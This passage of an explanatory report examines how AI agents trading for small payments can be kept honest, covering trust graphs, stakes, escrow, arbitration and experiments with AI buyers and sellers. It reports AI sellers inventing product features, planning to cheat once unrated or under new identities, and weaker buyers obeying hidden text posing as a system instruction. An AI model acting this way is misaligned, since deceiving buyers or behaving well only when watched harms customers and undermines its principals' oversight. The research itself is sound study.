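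Software outside the blockchain searches for routes from buyer to seller along one-way trust links with enough unused trust. The contract checks the proposed route itself, then sends the payment and reserves the trust in a single step. The blockchain processes payments one after another, so two payments can't use the same trust even if buyers submit them at the same time.

Losses are limited because any payment from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller has to reserve at least its own value on links that run from honest agents to dishonest ones. Such payments still awaiting a rating, plus any more the contract could accept, can't total more than the trust on those links. When Zhang and colleagues added as many as 10,000 Sybil identities to a simulated network, the limit didn't change. Under two rules based on the total number or value of positive ratings, 10,000 identities could attract 10,000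 times as much money as one.

This limit caps how much a cheat can take at one time, but not how much it can take in total. Suppose honest agents extend $10 of trust to a diesel seller that invents its prices, and buyers don't find out before the deadline for ratings. The contract treats their silence as neutral and frees the trust, so the seller can take another $10 the following week. After five weeks it has taken $50, although the limit was $10 throughout. If the buyers believe the prices and leave good ratings, the limit rises. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to check, but it also locks up honest sellers' trust for longer.

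Dishonest buyers can also do harm, because a bad rating destroys trust along the whole route. A cheat must first have a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest seller and rating it well. The contract also limits the number of links in a route. If the limit is *H*, a cheat can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it has paid to honest sellers, or up to $5 when *H* = 6. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, the average damage peaked at 3.6 times the payment.

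A cheat can do some harm without getting a bad rating. It can keep honest buyers from using a route by reserving it, not responding until the deadline, and then reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues suggest shorter routes and limits on how many payments a little-trusted buyer can have open, but leave this problem for later work.

### Who supplies the first trust

AgentValve begins with a set of agents called TrustRoots, which serve as its equivalent of EigenTrust's pre-trusted computers. When the system starts, they extend trust to selected agents. A new seller gets its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee for a link from a TrustRoot, as long as that TrustRoot has budget left. A new buyer can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot, from a seller that the TrustRoot already trusts for at least the purchase price.

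The security results assume that every TrustRoot is honest, but Zhang and colleagues don't say who should choose the TrustRoots. TrustRoots have less power than the central authority Douceur thought necessary, because they don't have to verify anyone's identity and the contract can admit new sellers without consulting them. But whoever sets their budgets decides how quickly outsiders can join, and a dishonest TrustRoot could trust a cheat's identities from the start.

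A trust network also needs enough links to be useful. Zhang and colleagues built one from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026. It had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. In a sample of 100 payments, 44 couldn't go through by any route because the links between buyer and seller didn't have enough capacity. With up to eight routes of ten links each, the system approved 50 of the 100. In denser artificial networks, it approved nearly all payments with just two routes of that length, so the low approval rate is mostly due to how few links there are today.

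Cost is the larger obstacle for one-cent purchases. At the Ethereum prices in the study, approving a payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 over a single direct link and about $0.11 to $0.56 over a route with eight links. A good rating afterwards adds $0.015 to $0.075. In the Ethereum data, 87% of transfers went to somebody the sender had paid before, so most payments might need only a direct link, but x402 buyers return much less often. A cheaper blockchain such as Base would lower all these amounts, though the study doesn't give prices for one.

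Looking up Anduin's ranking adds nothing to the cost of a payment, so the freight company could use the ranking alongside its own spending limits when it pays for the diesel figure.

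## Deposits, escrow and legal recourse

Under ratings and payment graphs, a dishonest seller loses future orders, which matters little if it is about to leave the market. A stake puts at risk money that the seller already has. The seller locks up the money in advance, and a contract "slashes" it (takes some or all of it) if somebody shows that the seller cheated.

### Adding a stake to the model

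Gatta and colleagues include stakes in their model of agents that can cheat and restart under a new name. An agent that handles business *v* per period locks up a stake of *sv*. A cheat still takes *θv* but loses the stake, so it nets (*θ* − *s*)*v*. An honest agent can't use the locked money for anything else, which costs it *a* per unit locked in each period and reduces its income from *fv* to (*f* − *as*)*v*.

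With *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, *β* = 0.9 and a re-entry cost *κ* of 0.05, agents with *v* above about 0.45 cheat if there is no stake. Now add a stake of *s* = 0.2, with *a* = 0.05. Honest income falls to 0.06 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.05 per unit, so honesty is worth 0.05*v*/0.1 = 0.5*v*. A cheat nets 0.7*v* − 0.2*v* = 0.5*v*, pays 0.05 to return, and restarts as an honest newcomer, which is worth 0.0045 today. Cheating is therefore worth 0.5*v* − 0.0455, so agents of every size do better by staying honest.

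A smaller stake would have been enough:

| Stake *s* | Honest income per unit | Agents that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | Those with *v* above 0.446 |
| 0.05 | 0.0575 | Those with *v* above 0.598 |
| 0.10 | 0.055 | Those with *v* above 0.901 |
| 0.11 | 0.0545 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.050 | None |

Gatta and colleagues advise keeping the stake as low as deterrence allows, because a higher stake also makes honest agents put in less effort. Locking up money makes extra business less profitable, so an agent gains less from the quality that would attract that business. One rule they suggest compares only this period's gains and ignores future trade, so it would set the stake far too high here, at 0.62, and cut honest income by more than half.

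These results still depend on a re-entry cost that honest newcomers couldn't afford. If new names are free, a stake of 0.2 deters nobody. To keep every agent honest, the stake must then be large enough that a cheat earns no more than an honest agent does in the same period. That requires *θ* − *s* ≤ *f* − *as*, or a stake of about 0.67. At that level an agent gains nothing by cheating even if it plans to leave tomorrow, so buyers don't need to know its history. However, the larger stake reduces honest income from 0.06 to 0.026.

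The model also assumes that every theft costs the cheat its stake. If buyers can prove only half of thefts and *s* = 0.2, a cheat expects to lose 0.1*v*, and cheating is profitable for agents with *v* above 0.455. That threshold is almost the same as with no stake, but honest agents still pay to lock up their money.

A seller could also use one stake to back many deals. A $10 stake may deter one $10 theft, but it won't deter a hundred on the same day. The contract would need to reserve part of the stake for each open deal, much as AgentValve reserves trust.

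### When a higher stake makes cheating more tempting

Raising the stake by one unit costs a cheat that unit once, but it costs an honest agent *a* in every period, for a total of *a*/(1 − *β*). If *a* is greater than 1 − *β*, the higher stake costs an honest agent more than it costs a cheat. This applies only above a certain volume, because a cheat that restarts also faces stakes on its later, smaller business. In the example above, *a* can't be that high, because the model requires it to be below the fee of 0.06, while 1 − *β* is 0.1.

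A stake can make cheating more tempting, as it does with values that Gatta and colleagues use in one of their numerical tests: *β* = 0.95, *f* = 0.1, *θ* = 0.99 and *a* = 0.075. If new names are free, raising the stake from zero to 0.5 for the largest agent, with *v* = 1, lowers the value of honesty from 2 to 1.25 and the value of cheating from 1.18 to 0.58. The advantage of honesty shrinks from 0.82 to 0.67, though the agent still does better by staying honest.

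The agents that cheat in this example are small, and the stake deters some of them in the usual way. Agents with *v* below 0.19 cheat when there is no stake, but a stake of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 0.12.

Gatta and colleagues prove that when records change very slowly and *a* is below *f*, a higher stake never enlarges the set of cheating agents. If *a* is above 1 − *β*, then *f* is too, so the future fees from a unit of business are worth more than the unit itself, and large agents are far from the point where they would cheat. The proof does not hold if locking up the stake costs more than the whole fee, a case the researchers leave for later work.

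The cost of a stake depends on what the agent locks up. Locking up stablecoins that it could lend out costs more than locking up tokens with few other uses, or a stake that earns interest. A token nobody wants costs little to lock up, but losing it is also a small penalty. Locking up money that could earn 5% a year costs only about 0.4% a month, so the 0.05 in the example is high unless periods are long or the seller has to borrow.

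### Escrow, step by step

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow contract for agents on Ethereum. Suppose the freight company wants a $20 report on its shipping contracts.

1. Its agent creates a job that names the seller, an evaluator and a deadline, and the two sides agree on the price.
2. The agent funds the job. The contract takes the $20, and the buyer can no longer withdraw it at will.
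3. The seller does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash. The report itself travels outside the blockchain.
4. The evaluator approves or rejects the work. If it approves, the contract pays the seller, minus any fees. If it rejects, the contract refunds the buyer.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

The buyer may name itself as the evaluator. It could then read the report, reject it and get its $20 back. Escrow in this form protects the buyer by moving the risk to the seller, which needs to know the buyer's reputation. An outside evaluator reduces that risk, but if its server crashes and it misses the deadline, the seller isn't paid for its work.

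Escrow protects only the money it holds. Crapis and colleagues sketch an extension for jobs in which the buyer hands over capital, such as converting one currency into another. Their contract keeps the service fee in escrow but forwards the capital to the seller at the start. If the seller then disappears, the buyer gets the fee back, but none of the listed steps returns the capital, so a buyer that sent $1,000 to be converted for a $1 fee could recover only the $1.

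Crapis and colleagues recommend recording each job's outcome as a rating on ERC-8004, with approval counting in the seller's favour. This would tie ratings to actual jobs, as very few ratings are now. But the buyer, the seller and whoever approves the work don't have to be separate parties, so one principal could build a good record by hiring its own agent and approving the work, paying only fees.

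ERC-8183 is still a draft, but BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported in April that BNB Chain already had a live implementation and that Virtuals had launched its own version in March on Arbitrum, another blockchain.

### Who judges the evaluator

The standard provides no appeal against the evaluator's decision. A dishonest evaluator can approve bad work or reject good work, so Crapis and colleagues advise using evaluators with a reputation or a stake when a job is valuable. The buyer still has to decide whom to trust, but this may be easier with evaluators than with sellers, because a few evaluators could each handle thousands of jobs and build long records.

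Evaluators' pay can bias them. In the standard's sample code, the evaluator receives its share of the price only if it approves the work. With a 5% share, it would earn a dollar for approving the $20 report and nothing for rejecting it. Paying the same amount for either verdict would remove this bias.

A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion on an Ethereum forum proposes that evaluators put up stakes and that a program assign them to jobs at random, with larger stakes giving a better chance of selection, so that buyers can't choose friendly evaluators. But a cheater that owns 30% of the money staked would judge its own job 30% of the time. With three evaluators and a majority vote, it would control the verdict 22% of the time, and the evaluation would cost three times as much. Another post in the thread announces an evaluator service on a test network that charges a fixed fee per evaluation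 and doesn't yet require a stake.

Somebody also has to decide when an evaluator should lose its stake. A reliable figure published the next day could settle the question for a diesel price, but when a report has no single right answer, the only test may be whether other evaluators agree. Evaluators then earn the most by guessing the majority's opinion.

This kind of escrow costs too much for most current purchases. Ramji and colleagues cite minimums of around one dollar for evaluation, a hundred times the typical payment. Even if evaluation were free, someone would have to pay the network fees for creating, pricing, funding, submitting and approving the job. If each step cost as much as posting a rating on Base, all five would cost about 1.4 cents, more than the diesel price itself.

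The value of a check depends on how much the buyer could lose, which may be far more than it paid for the delivery. If one delivery in ten is bad and the evaluator catches every bad one, a $1 check is worthwhile when a bad delivery would cost the buyer more than $10. An invented diesel price could easily cost the freight company that much. But an evaluator can check the diesel price only if it has its own reliable source, and the company would then do better to buy the diesel price from the evaluator.

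Spot-checking one purchase in a thousand reduces the average cost of checking to a tenth of a cent per purchase. A seller that gains one cent from each invented price is then caught once in a thousand times, so it must have more than $10 at stake to be deterred. A busy seller could afford that, but the typical paid agent on Base has earned far less.

### Checking how the seller did the work

ERC-8004's design includes a third registry, for validation. In the draft published by Ethereum, the seller's owner names a validator and supplies the job's inputs and outputs. The validator returns a score from 0 to 100, which it can update later. Because the seller's side chooses the validator, buyers have to decide which validators they trust. The draft leaves it to others to decide how validators are paid and slashed.

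Validators could run the job again, with a stake they would lose if they reported a false result. They could check a zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) proof, which shows cryptographically that a particular model produced the output. Or they could rely on secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about which program it ran.

| Method | For the contract summary | For the diesel price |
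|---|---|---|
| Running the job again | Works if the validator has the same model version and settings | Works only if the port's web page hasn't changed |
| Cryptographic proof | Can show that the declared model wrote the summary | Can show how the program processed the page, but not that the page was genuine |
| Secure hardware | Works if the model runs on that hardware | Can show that the approved scraper ran |

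These methods would catch the contract seller that switches to a cheaper model, but not the strong model's own mistakes or a scraper that breaks while its code stays the same. Validation can show that a result is right only when correctness can be defined in a program, as with code that must pass a fixed set of tests.

Rerunning the summary costs about as much as writing it did, which was six cents for the strong model. Proofs for large models usually take far more computation than the job itself. Secure hardware is cheaper to use, but buyers have to trust its manufacturer.

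There is little public evidence that agents use such validation for routine purchases. CryptoSlate lists staking, zkML and secure hardware as possible ways to verify work or back an evaluator's judgment, but reports that none is yet a settled standard for agent commerce.

### Proving what two agents agreed

A buyer that can't prevent a loss may want to recover it. US law allows software to form contracts, even if no person reviewed the terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published on 24 June 2026, describes a way to prove what those terms were. The association, which provides arbitration (private dispute resolution that courts can enforce), runs the protocol with Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and Circle are among the founding contributors.

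Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms and checks them against a hash that the seller has quoted. If the agent accepts the terms, the hash is recorded with the payment and both sides keep a copy of the text. In a dispute, either side can recompute the hash from its copy to show which terms applied. The terms can also name the governing law and how disputes will be settled.

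The association says this makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The record could show that the diesel seller promised this morning's price, but to show that the seller sent something else, the buyer would also need the seller's signed answer and evidence of the true price. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or settle whether an agent had authority to agree.

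Courts will have to decide such points with rules written for people. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* describes a paper by Bridget McCormack, who heads the association, and the law professor David Hoffman, which predicts that the results will be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. The association has an interest in that prediction, since it sells dispute resolution and has set up a panel of arbitrators for blockchain cases, but the warning about cost is clearly right for small purchases.

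### What a court can reach without a principal

An arbitrator can order a seller to pay, but if the buyer knows the seller only by its wallet address, the buyer has nobody to notify of the claim and no bank account to pursue. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* points out that legal systems depend on being able to verify who is taking part.

A court may still be able to act through companies that deal with the seller. It could order an exchange or a web host to reveal its customer's name, or order Circle to freeze the USDC in the seller's wallet. This helps only if the company is under the court's jurisdiction, knows who its customer is, and acts before the money moves. An arbitrator has less power over these companies because they never agreed to the arbitration.

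The two sides can avoid part of this problem by locking up money in advance. ERC-8183 allows any address to serve as evaluator, so they could name an arbitrator. The arbitrator could pay the seller or refund the buyer without learning who either of them is. A staking contract could also let an arbitrator slash a stake. But the arbitrator can award only what is locked up, and under ERC-8183 it has to decide before the deadline, after which the buyer can take the money back.

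### Which deals still need a reputation

The right tool depends mainly on how much is at risk and how much recourse costs. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* page recommends escrow for high-value commitments, reputation for lasting relationships, and checks around the time of payment for large numbers of small commitments, where later disputes would cost too much. Agents that buy from strangers for a cent rarely have lasting relationships, but they can seldom afford the alternatives to reputation.

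| Deal | What could replace the seller's reputation | What the buyer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code that must pass fixed tests | Escrow with a program as evaluator | Whether the tests cover everything it needs |
| A $200 report | Escrow with an outside evaluator | The evaluator's reputation |
| Ten-cent summaries from a busy seller | A large stake and random reruns | Whether the declared model is good enough |
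| A large order from a verified company | For deliberate cheating, a contract and arbitration | Whether the company is competent and able to pay |
| A one-cent diesel price from an unknown wallet | Nothing at a sensible cost | Almost everything |

Smaller stakes and partial escrow only supplement a reputation. In the worked case, a stake of 0.11 keeps agents honest because they also have future trade to lose. A seller with a good record could therefore offer a smaller stake than a stranger and keep more of its fee.

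If the freight company quotes a customer a price based on a false figure, none of the automatic tools covers its loss. Escrow would return the one cent it paid, and slashing would punish the seller but might not compensate the company. To recover the rest, the company would need a claim against a known seller whose terms accepted that liability, and a seller that charges one cent has a strong incentive to exclude it.

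## Whether reputation favours trustworthy agents over opportunistic ones

A rating can save one buyer from a bad deal without making honest sellers any more common. For that, honest agents have to win more business than cheats do, and the people who deploy agents have to copy what wins. This process is selection, and reputation pushes it towards honesty only if four conditions hold:

- Buyers choose sellers by their records.
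- The records reflect how sellers behaved.
- A seller with a bad record can't cheaply return under a new name.
- Principals whose agents lose business replace them with better ones.

Reputation favours trustworthy agents only if buyers choose sellers by their accurate records, rather than taking the first one listed, and cheats can't shed their records by changing names.

### What AI buyers respond to

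Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had AI models choose one of eight products laid out in two rows of four. They used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and made 500 versions of the page for each. In each version they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

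The table shows how each change affects a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for reviews and for the top row follow from the study's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
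| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

These buyers respond strongly to ratings, but a place in the top row influenced Claude Sonnet 4's choices as much as an extra quarter of a star. Telling the models to ignore position did little to change this. The effect also persisted when the web page was replaced with a plain ranked list of data, which is probably how an agent would see a catalogue of sellers.

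The models were also less reliable than the averages suggest. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a different one 28.7% of the time, and the older GPT-4o did so 71.7% of the time. The models made fewer mistakes when the gap in ratings was larger.

Buyers' sensitivity to ratings helps honest sellers only if the ratings are real. If an extra tenth of a star can raise sales by half or more, a seller has a good reason to buy fake ratings, which cost less than a cent each on the Base blockchain.

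In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a more complete market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received. Depending on the model, customers' agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. The market had no ratings or repeat dealing, so the experiment can't show whether a bad record would outweigh a quick reply. If it wouldn't, sellers would gain more by replying faster than by doing better work.

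Position in the search results made little difference to the leading models in this market, unlike in the mock shop. One likely reason is that buyers in this market questioned the sellers, while the mock shop's buyers had to choose from the page alone.

Bansal's team also let businesses lie. Some made up awards, some made up customer reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and hidden text posing as a system instruction often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

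Less obvious lies work better on AI buyers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with false features added, such as a claim to be waterproof. When the dishonest listing had only one false feature, the most sceptical model, Gemma 3 27B, chose it 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95% of the time. An invented feature is harder to dismiss as boasting than an invented award because it looks like the information a buyer wants.

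### Buyers who can recognise a cheat

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests whether AI buyers avoid sellers that have already cheated them. The market resembles car repair. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. A big repair costs the seller 6 dollars and fixes either problem, while a small repair costs 2 dollars and fixes only a small problem. A successful repair is worth 10 dollars to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market keeps 1.60 dollars.

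In each market, four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, played 16 rounds. In half the markets, the sellers kept the same label, so a buyer could remember which of them had let it down. Buyers saw only their own history, so the experiment tests private memory, not public ratings.

Letting buyers recognise sellers had no consistent benefit. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff planned the cheap repair for practically every big problem, whether or not buyers could recognise them, and buyers kept coming back because prices were low. As a group, these buyers earned 55 dollars over the 16 rounds when sellers were recognisable and 160 dollars when they weren't. They could have had 102 dollars by staying at home. When sellers had no stated goal, buyers earned 184 dollars when sellers were recognisable and 103 dollars when they weren't.

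People did somewhat better under the same rules. In the human experiment that Erlei and Meub use for comparison, the share of big problems that got the cheap repair fell from 73% to 64% when buyers could recognise sellers, and overcharging fell from 79% to 62%.

All these buyers were models from 2024 or 2025. In the payment benchmark described earlier, success against dishonest sellers ranged from 8% to 100% across newer configurations, so a principal can already choose a much better buyer, though that buyer would still need informative reputation records.

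### Complaints from satisfied customers

A reputation record can also drive out honest sellers if it counts other people's mistakes against them. Yang's team simulated a platform whose only evidence about whether a listing is true is the number of customers who complain. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake.

A flat penalty for every complaint therefore hurts honest sellers too. In the simulation, an honest seller kept 91% of its sales under a strong flat penalty and 96% under the beta score. Losing 9% of sales to mistaken complaints could force a seller with a thin margin out of the market.

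The researchers' alternative ignores complaints up to a threshold. If *D* is the share of customers who complain and *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, the seller loses

*c*(1 + *λr*) × (*D* − *τ*)

of its reputation whenever *D* is above *τ*. Here *c* sets the overall severity and *τ* is 7.5%, a little above the rate of mistaken complaints. The factor *λ*, about 3.6, makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, because the model assumes that customers check trusted sellers less carefully. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule.

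The threshold also lets a seller mislead some customers without being penalised. Suppose only 30% of misled customers complain, compared with 5% of satisfied ones. A seller that misleads 10% of its customers then gets complaints from 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 7.5% of them, which is at the threshold, so it isn't penalised. If misled customers hardly complain more often than satisfied ones, no threshold can separate honest sellers from cheats.

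### How much buyers have to know

By the rule of Nowak and Sigmund that Hu and colleagues cite, cooperation among strangers can last if *q*, the chance that an agent knows its partner's record, is greater than the cost of helping, *c*, divided by the benefit to the partner, *b*:

*q* > *c*/*b*.

To see why, suppose nearly every agent helps its partner unless it knows the partner is a defector, an agent that never helps. A helper receives *b* and gives up *c*, so it earns *b* − *c* per round. A defector gives up nothing but gets help only from agents that don't recognise it, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping earns more when *b* − *c* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to the rule above. If *c* = 2, *b* = 10 and *q* = 0.5, a helper earns 8 and a defector earns 5.

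Whitewashing lowers the chance of recognising a defector. Suppose a share *w* of defectors appear as newcomers at any time, and agents help newcomers. The chance of recognising a defector is then *q*(1 − *w*), and the condition becomes

*q*(1 − *w*) > *c*/*b*.

If buyers know half of all records (*q* = 0.5) and *c*/*b* = 0.2, defectors earn more than helpers when *w* is above 0.6.

The rule describes a market where nearly everyone already helps. Where defectors are common, helpers get less help and waste more of their own. Let *x* be the share of helpers. A helper receives *xb* on average and pays *c* unless it recognises a defector, while a defector receives *x*(1 − *q*)*b*. Helpers then earn more only if

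*x* > *c*(1 − *q*)/[*q*(*b* − *c*)],

with *q*(1 − *w*) in place of *q* if there is whitewashing. For *c* = 2, *b* = 10 and *q* = 0.5, this gives:

| Share of defectors that appear as newcomers | Chance of recognising a defector | Share of helpers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 100% |

A market can therefore satisfy the rule and still drift towards cheating if it starts with too few honest agents. At *w* = 0.4, for example, honest agents become less common unless they already make up 58% of the market.

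Sellers, unlike the helpers in this model, get paid. If the price is *p* and honest work costs *k*, an honest seller earns *p* − *k* per sale, while a cheat that does no work earns *p* from every buyer that doesn't recognise it. Honesty therefore earns more when *q*, the chance that a buyer recognises a cheat, is above *k*/*p*. If a seller charges one cent for a diesel price that costs 0.8 cents to collect, buyers have to recognise cheats more than 80% of the time. If collecting it costs a tenth of a cent, they have to recognise them more than 10% of the time. Rated agents on ERC-8004 have only a few ratings each, and most of those ratings aren't tied to a purchase, so buyers there probably recognise cheats much less than 80% of the time.

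### Reputation and gossip among AI agents

Experiments with groups of AI agents show that reputation can sustain cooperation, though under easy conditions. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 GPT-4o mini agents play three games, with some agents prompted to be public-spirited and others selfish. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme that inconvenienced them but helped the group. In the third, an investor handed money to a partner, which could share the profit as agreed or keep it.

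With the reputation system, RepuNet, each agent described and scored its partner's standing and its own after an encounter. It could also pass on gossip and decide whom to deal with again. The researchers then removed parts of the system. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
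| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, probably because 20 agents soon get to know one another directly. On x402, by contrast, about half of buyer–seller pairs have only one payment between them. The 20 agents also couldn't change their names, so none could escape a bad record. Asking an agent to describe its own reputation after every encounter may itself encourage good behaviour, whatever its actual reputation.

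Around 90% of the gossip was positive. If agents in a real market prefer praising good partners to warning about bad ones, their ratings will be inflated, much as people's are.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents played a helping game like Nowak and Sigmund's in which no pair met twice, so an agent could learn about a partner only from others. After each round, the recipient could broadcast a message about how the donor had behaved.

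Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*. Purely selfish agents can provably sustain cooperation through reputation if the game has no known end and *γ*, the weight that agents give to the next round's payoff, is at least *c*/*b*. Universal cheating is also an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one that helps. If all the agents know which round is the last, cheating is the only equilibrium. No agent has a reason to help in the last round, so none has a reason to protect its reputation in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

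Across eight models in one study, gossip increased cooperation, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent cheats. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 in chat mode and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time even though it gained nothing by doing so. Reasoning models cooperated only when a good reputation would benefit them, while chat models often cooperated either way.

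### Getting from lost sales to better agents

Lost business changes behaviour only if somebody connects the loss to its cause, and the agents themselves often don't. In Yang's study, AI sellers wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues, knowing only some of each product's true features. They were told to be honest but were also under pressure to outsell their rivals. Across six wordings of the honesty instruction and four models, between 43% and 93% of the features they added were false.

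These sellers lost customers when their reputation fell, but the loss alone barely changed what they wrote. They invented fewer features when each drop in score was followed by a short note reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt either. The note contained no mention of honesty. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect, so the improvement didn't come merely from being told to reflect.

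When the note disappeared after the score recovered, the sellers went back to inventing features. They stayed more honest only if the note remained in their instructions for the rest of the run. Compared with sellers that lost no customers by lying, the sellers that kept the note had a share of false features that was 57 and 62 percentage points lower for the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. About a fifth of the features that Llama 3.3 added were still false. A principal that reads its sales figures could add such a note itself.

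A principal can also change the agent's goal, which had a much larger effect in Erlei and Meub's repair market. Their fairness prompt told sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer. This replaced the profit motive, whereas Yang's honesty instruction was given alongside a demand to win. The table covers markets where buyers could recognise sellers. In the last column, sellers could charge only for the repair they carried out.

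| Sellers' stated goal | Big problems given the cheap repair | Seller's profit per round, free billing | Seller's profit per round, matching bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 100% | $1.57 | $0.85 |
| None | 87% | $2.17 | $0.87 |
| Fairness | 5% | $0.93 | $1.15 |
| Joint payoff | 3% | −$1.06 | $0.37 |

A principal would lose money by making its agent fair if sellers could bill freely. When the bill had to match the work, fair sellers earned about a third more than selfish ones, so principals would have a reason to choose fairness.

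But each market contained only one kind of seller. Buyers paid fair sellers twice as much as selfish ones (about $5.80 against $2.90), and buyers in the fair sellers' markets could not switch to a selfish seller. Since GPT-5.1 buyers chose mainly by price, a selfish seller charging less might well have taken the fair sellers' trade.

None of these experiments included principals that could withdraw a failing agent and deploy another. The best evidence about such withdrawals comes from human sellers, who were more likely to leave eBay and the drug market Agora when their ratings were poor.

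### Agents that keep their word and agents that calculate

A committed agent keeps its word even when breaking it would earn more, while a calculating agent keeps its word only when doing so earns more. As long as others can see what they do, both deliver good work and build the same record. Their behaviour differs when a deal is unobserved, is the last one, or is large enough to be worth more than the agent's reputation (the section on cheating and starting again gives the thresholds).

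*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports calculating behaviour by sellers in a simulated shop where buyers and sellers both ran on GPT-4o. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality product advertised honestly and $6 on a bad one advertised as good. A cheated buyer lost $4, and ratings were the buyers' only protection.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked about their plans. Every seller indicated that it would exploit the end of the game, when ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63% indicated that they would return under a new identity, and 43% that they would cheat early on, before the first ratings appeared, but only about 13% of sales were counterfeit. The questions may have suggested some of these plans to the sellers, but the gap fits agents that behave well only while they are being rated.

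In a second version, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A cheating seller's expected profit was $6 minus $8 times the chance of a successful challenge, so honesty was more profitable once that chance was above one in four. Counterfeits fell to 3% of sales. But when the researchers added a price war, there were about as many counterfeits with deposits as without them.

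### Why the calculating agent may win

A calculating agent can act like a committed one on most deals and steal when stealing earns more. Suppose both earn 0.06 on an ordinary deal, the fee used in earlier examples, and a theft earns 0.7. If one deal in twenty is completely unobserved, the calculating agent earns 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.092 per deal, or 53% more than the committed agent. Their ratings are identical because nobody observes the thefts. The calculating agent's reputation therefore helps it attract the customers it steals from, and principals that copy the most profitable agents will copy it.

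The committed agent has an advantage if the calculating one misjudges which deals are unobserved. Let *m* be the chance that a theft is discovered and ends the agent's trade. Stealing gains an extra 0.64. At *β* = 0.95, the honest income from the next period onwards is worth 1.14 today, so stealing pays if *m* is below 0.56. At *β* = 0.99, that income is worth 5.94, so *m* has to be below 0.11. An agent with a long future can lose a lot if it slightly underestimates *m*. But an agent that estimates *m* correctly never does worse than a committed one, because it can always choose to be honest.

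Some models have been poor at judging when dishonesty is profitable. Yang's team told sellers to lie just enough to stay below the complaint threshold. The sellers lied far more than that, inventing 47% to 77% of the features they added, and their reputations collapsed. In the repair market with free billing, sellers told to maximise their own payoff earned less than sellers with no stated goal. This weakness will probably fade. In Zhu's results, reasoning models already follow incentives more closely than chat models do, and models that do so will also be better at detecting when dishonesty earns more.

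Audits reduce the number of unobserved deals. At *β* = 0.99, checking 11% of the seemingly unobserved deals would be enough to deter a calculating agent that knew the rate. Both kinds of agent would then behave alike, but somebody has to pay for the checks. That cost gives a committed agent an advantage only if buyers can tell that it needs fewer checks.

The same is true of large orders. In the earlier example, a buyer that loses ten times as much from a bad deal as it gains from a good one shouldn't place a large order unless it is at least 91% sure the seller won't cheat. Buyers would reserve such orders for a seller that could prove its commitment. These orders might give the committed agent described above the 53% more business it needs to match the calculating agent's income.

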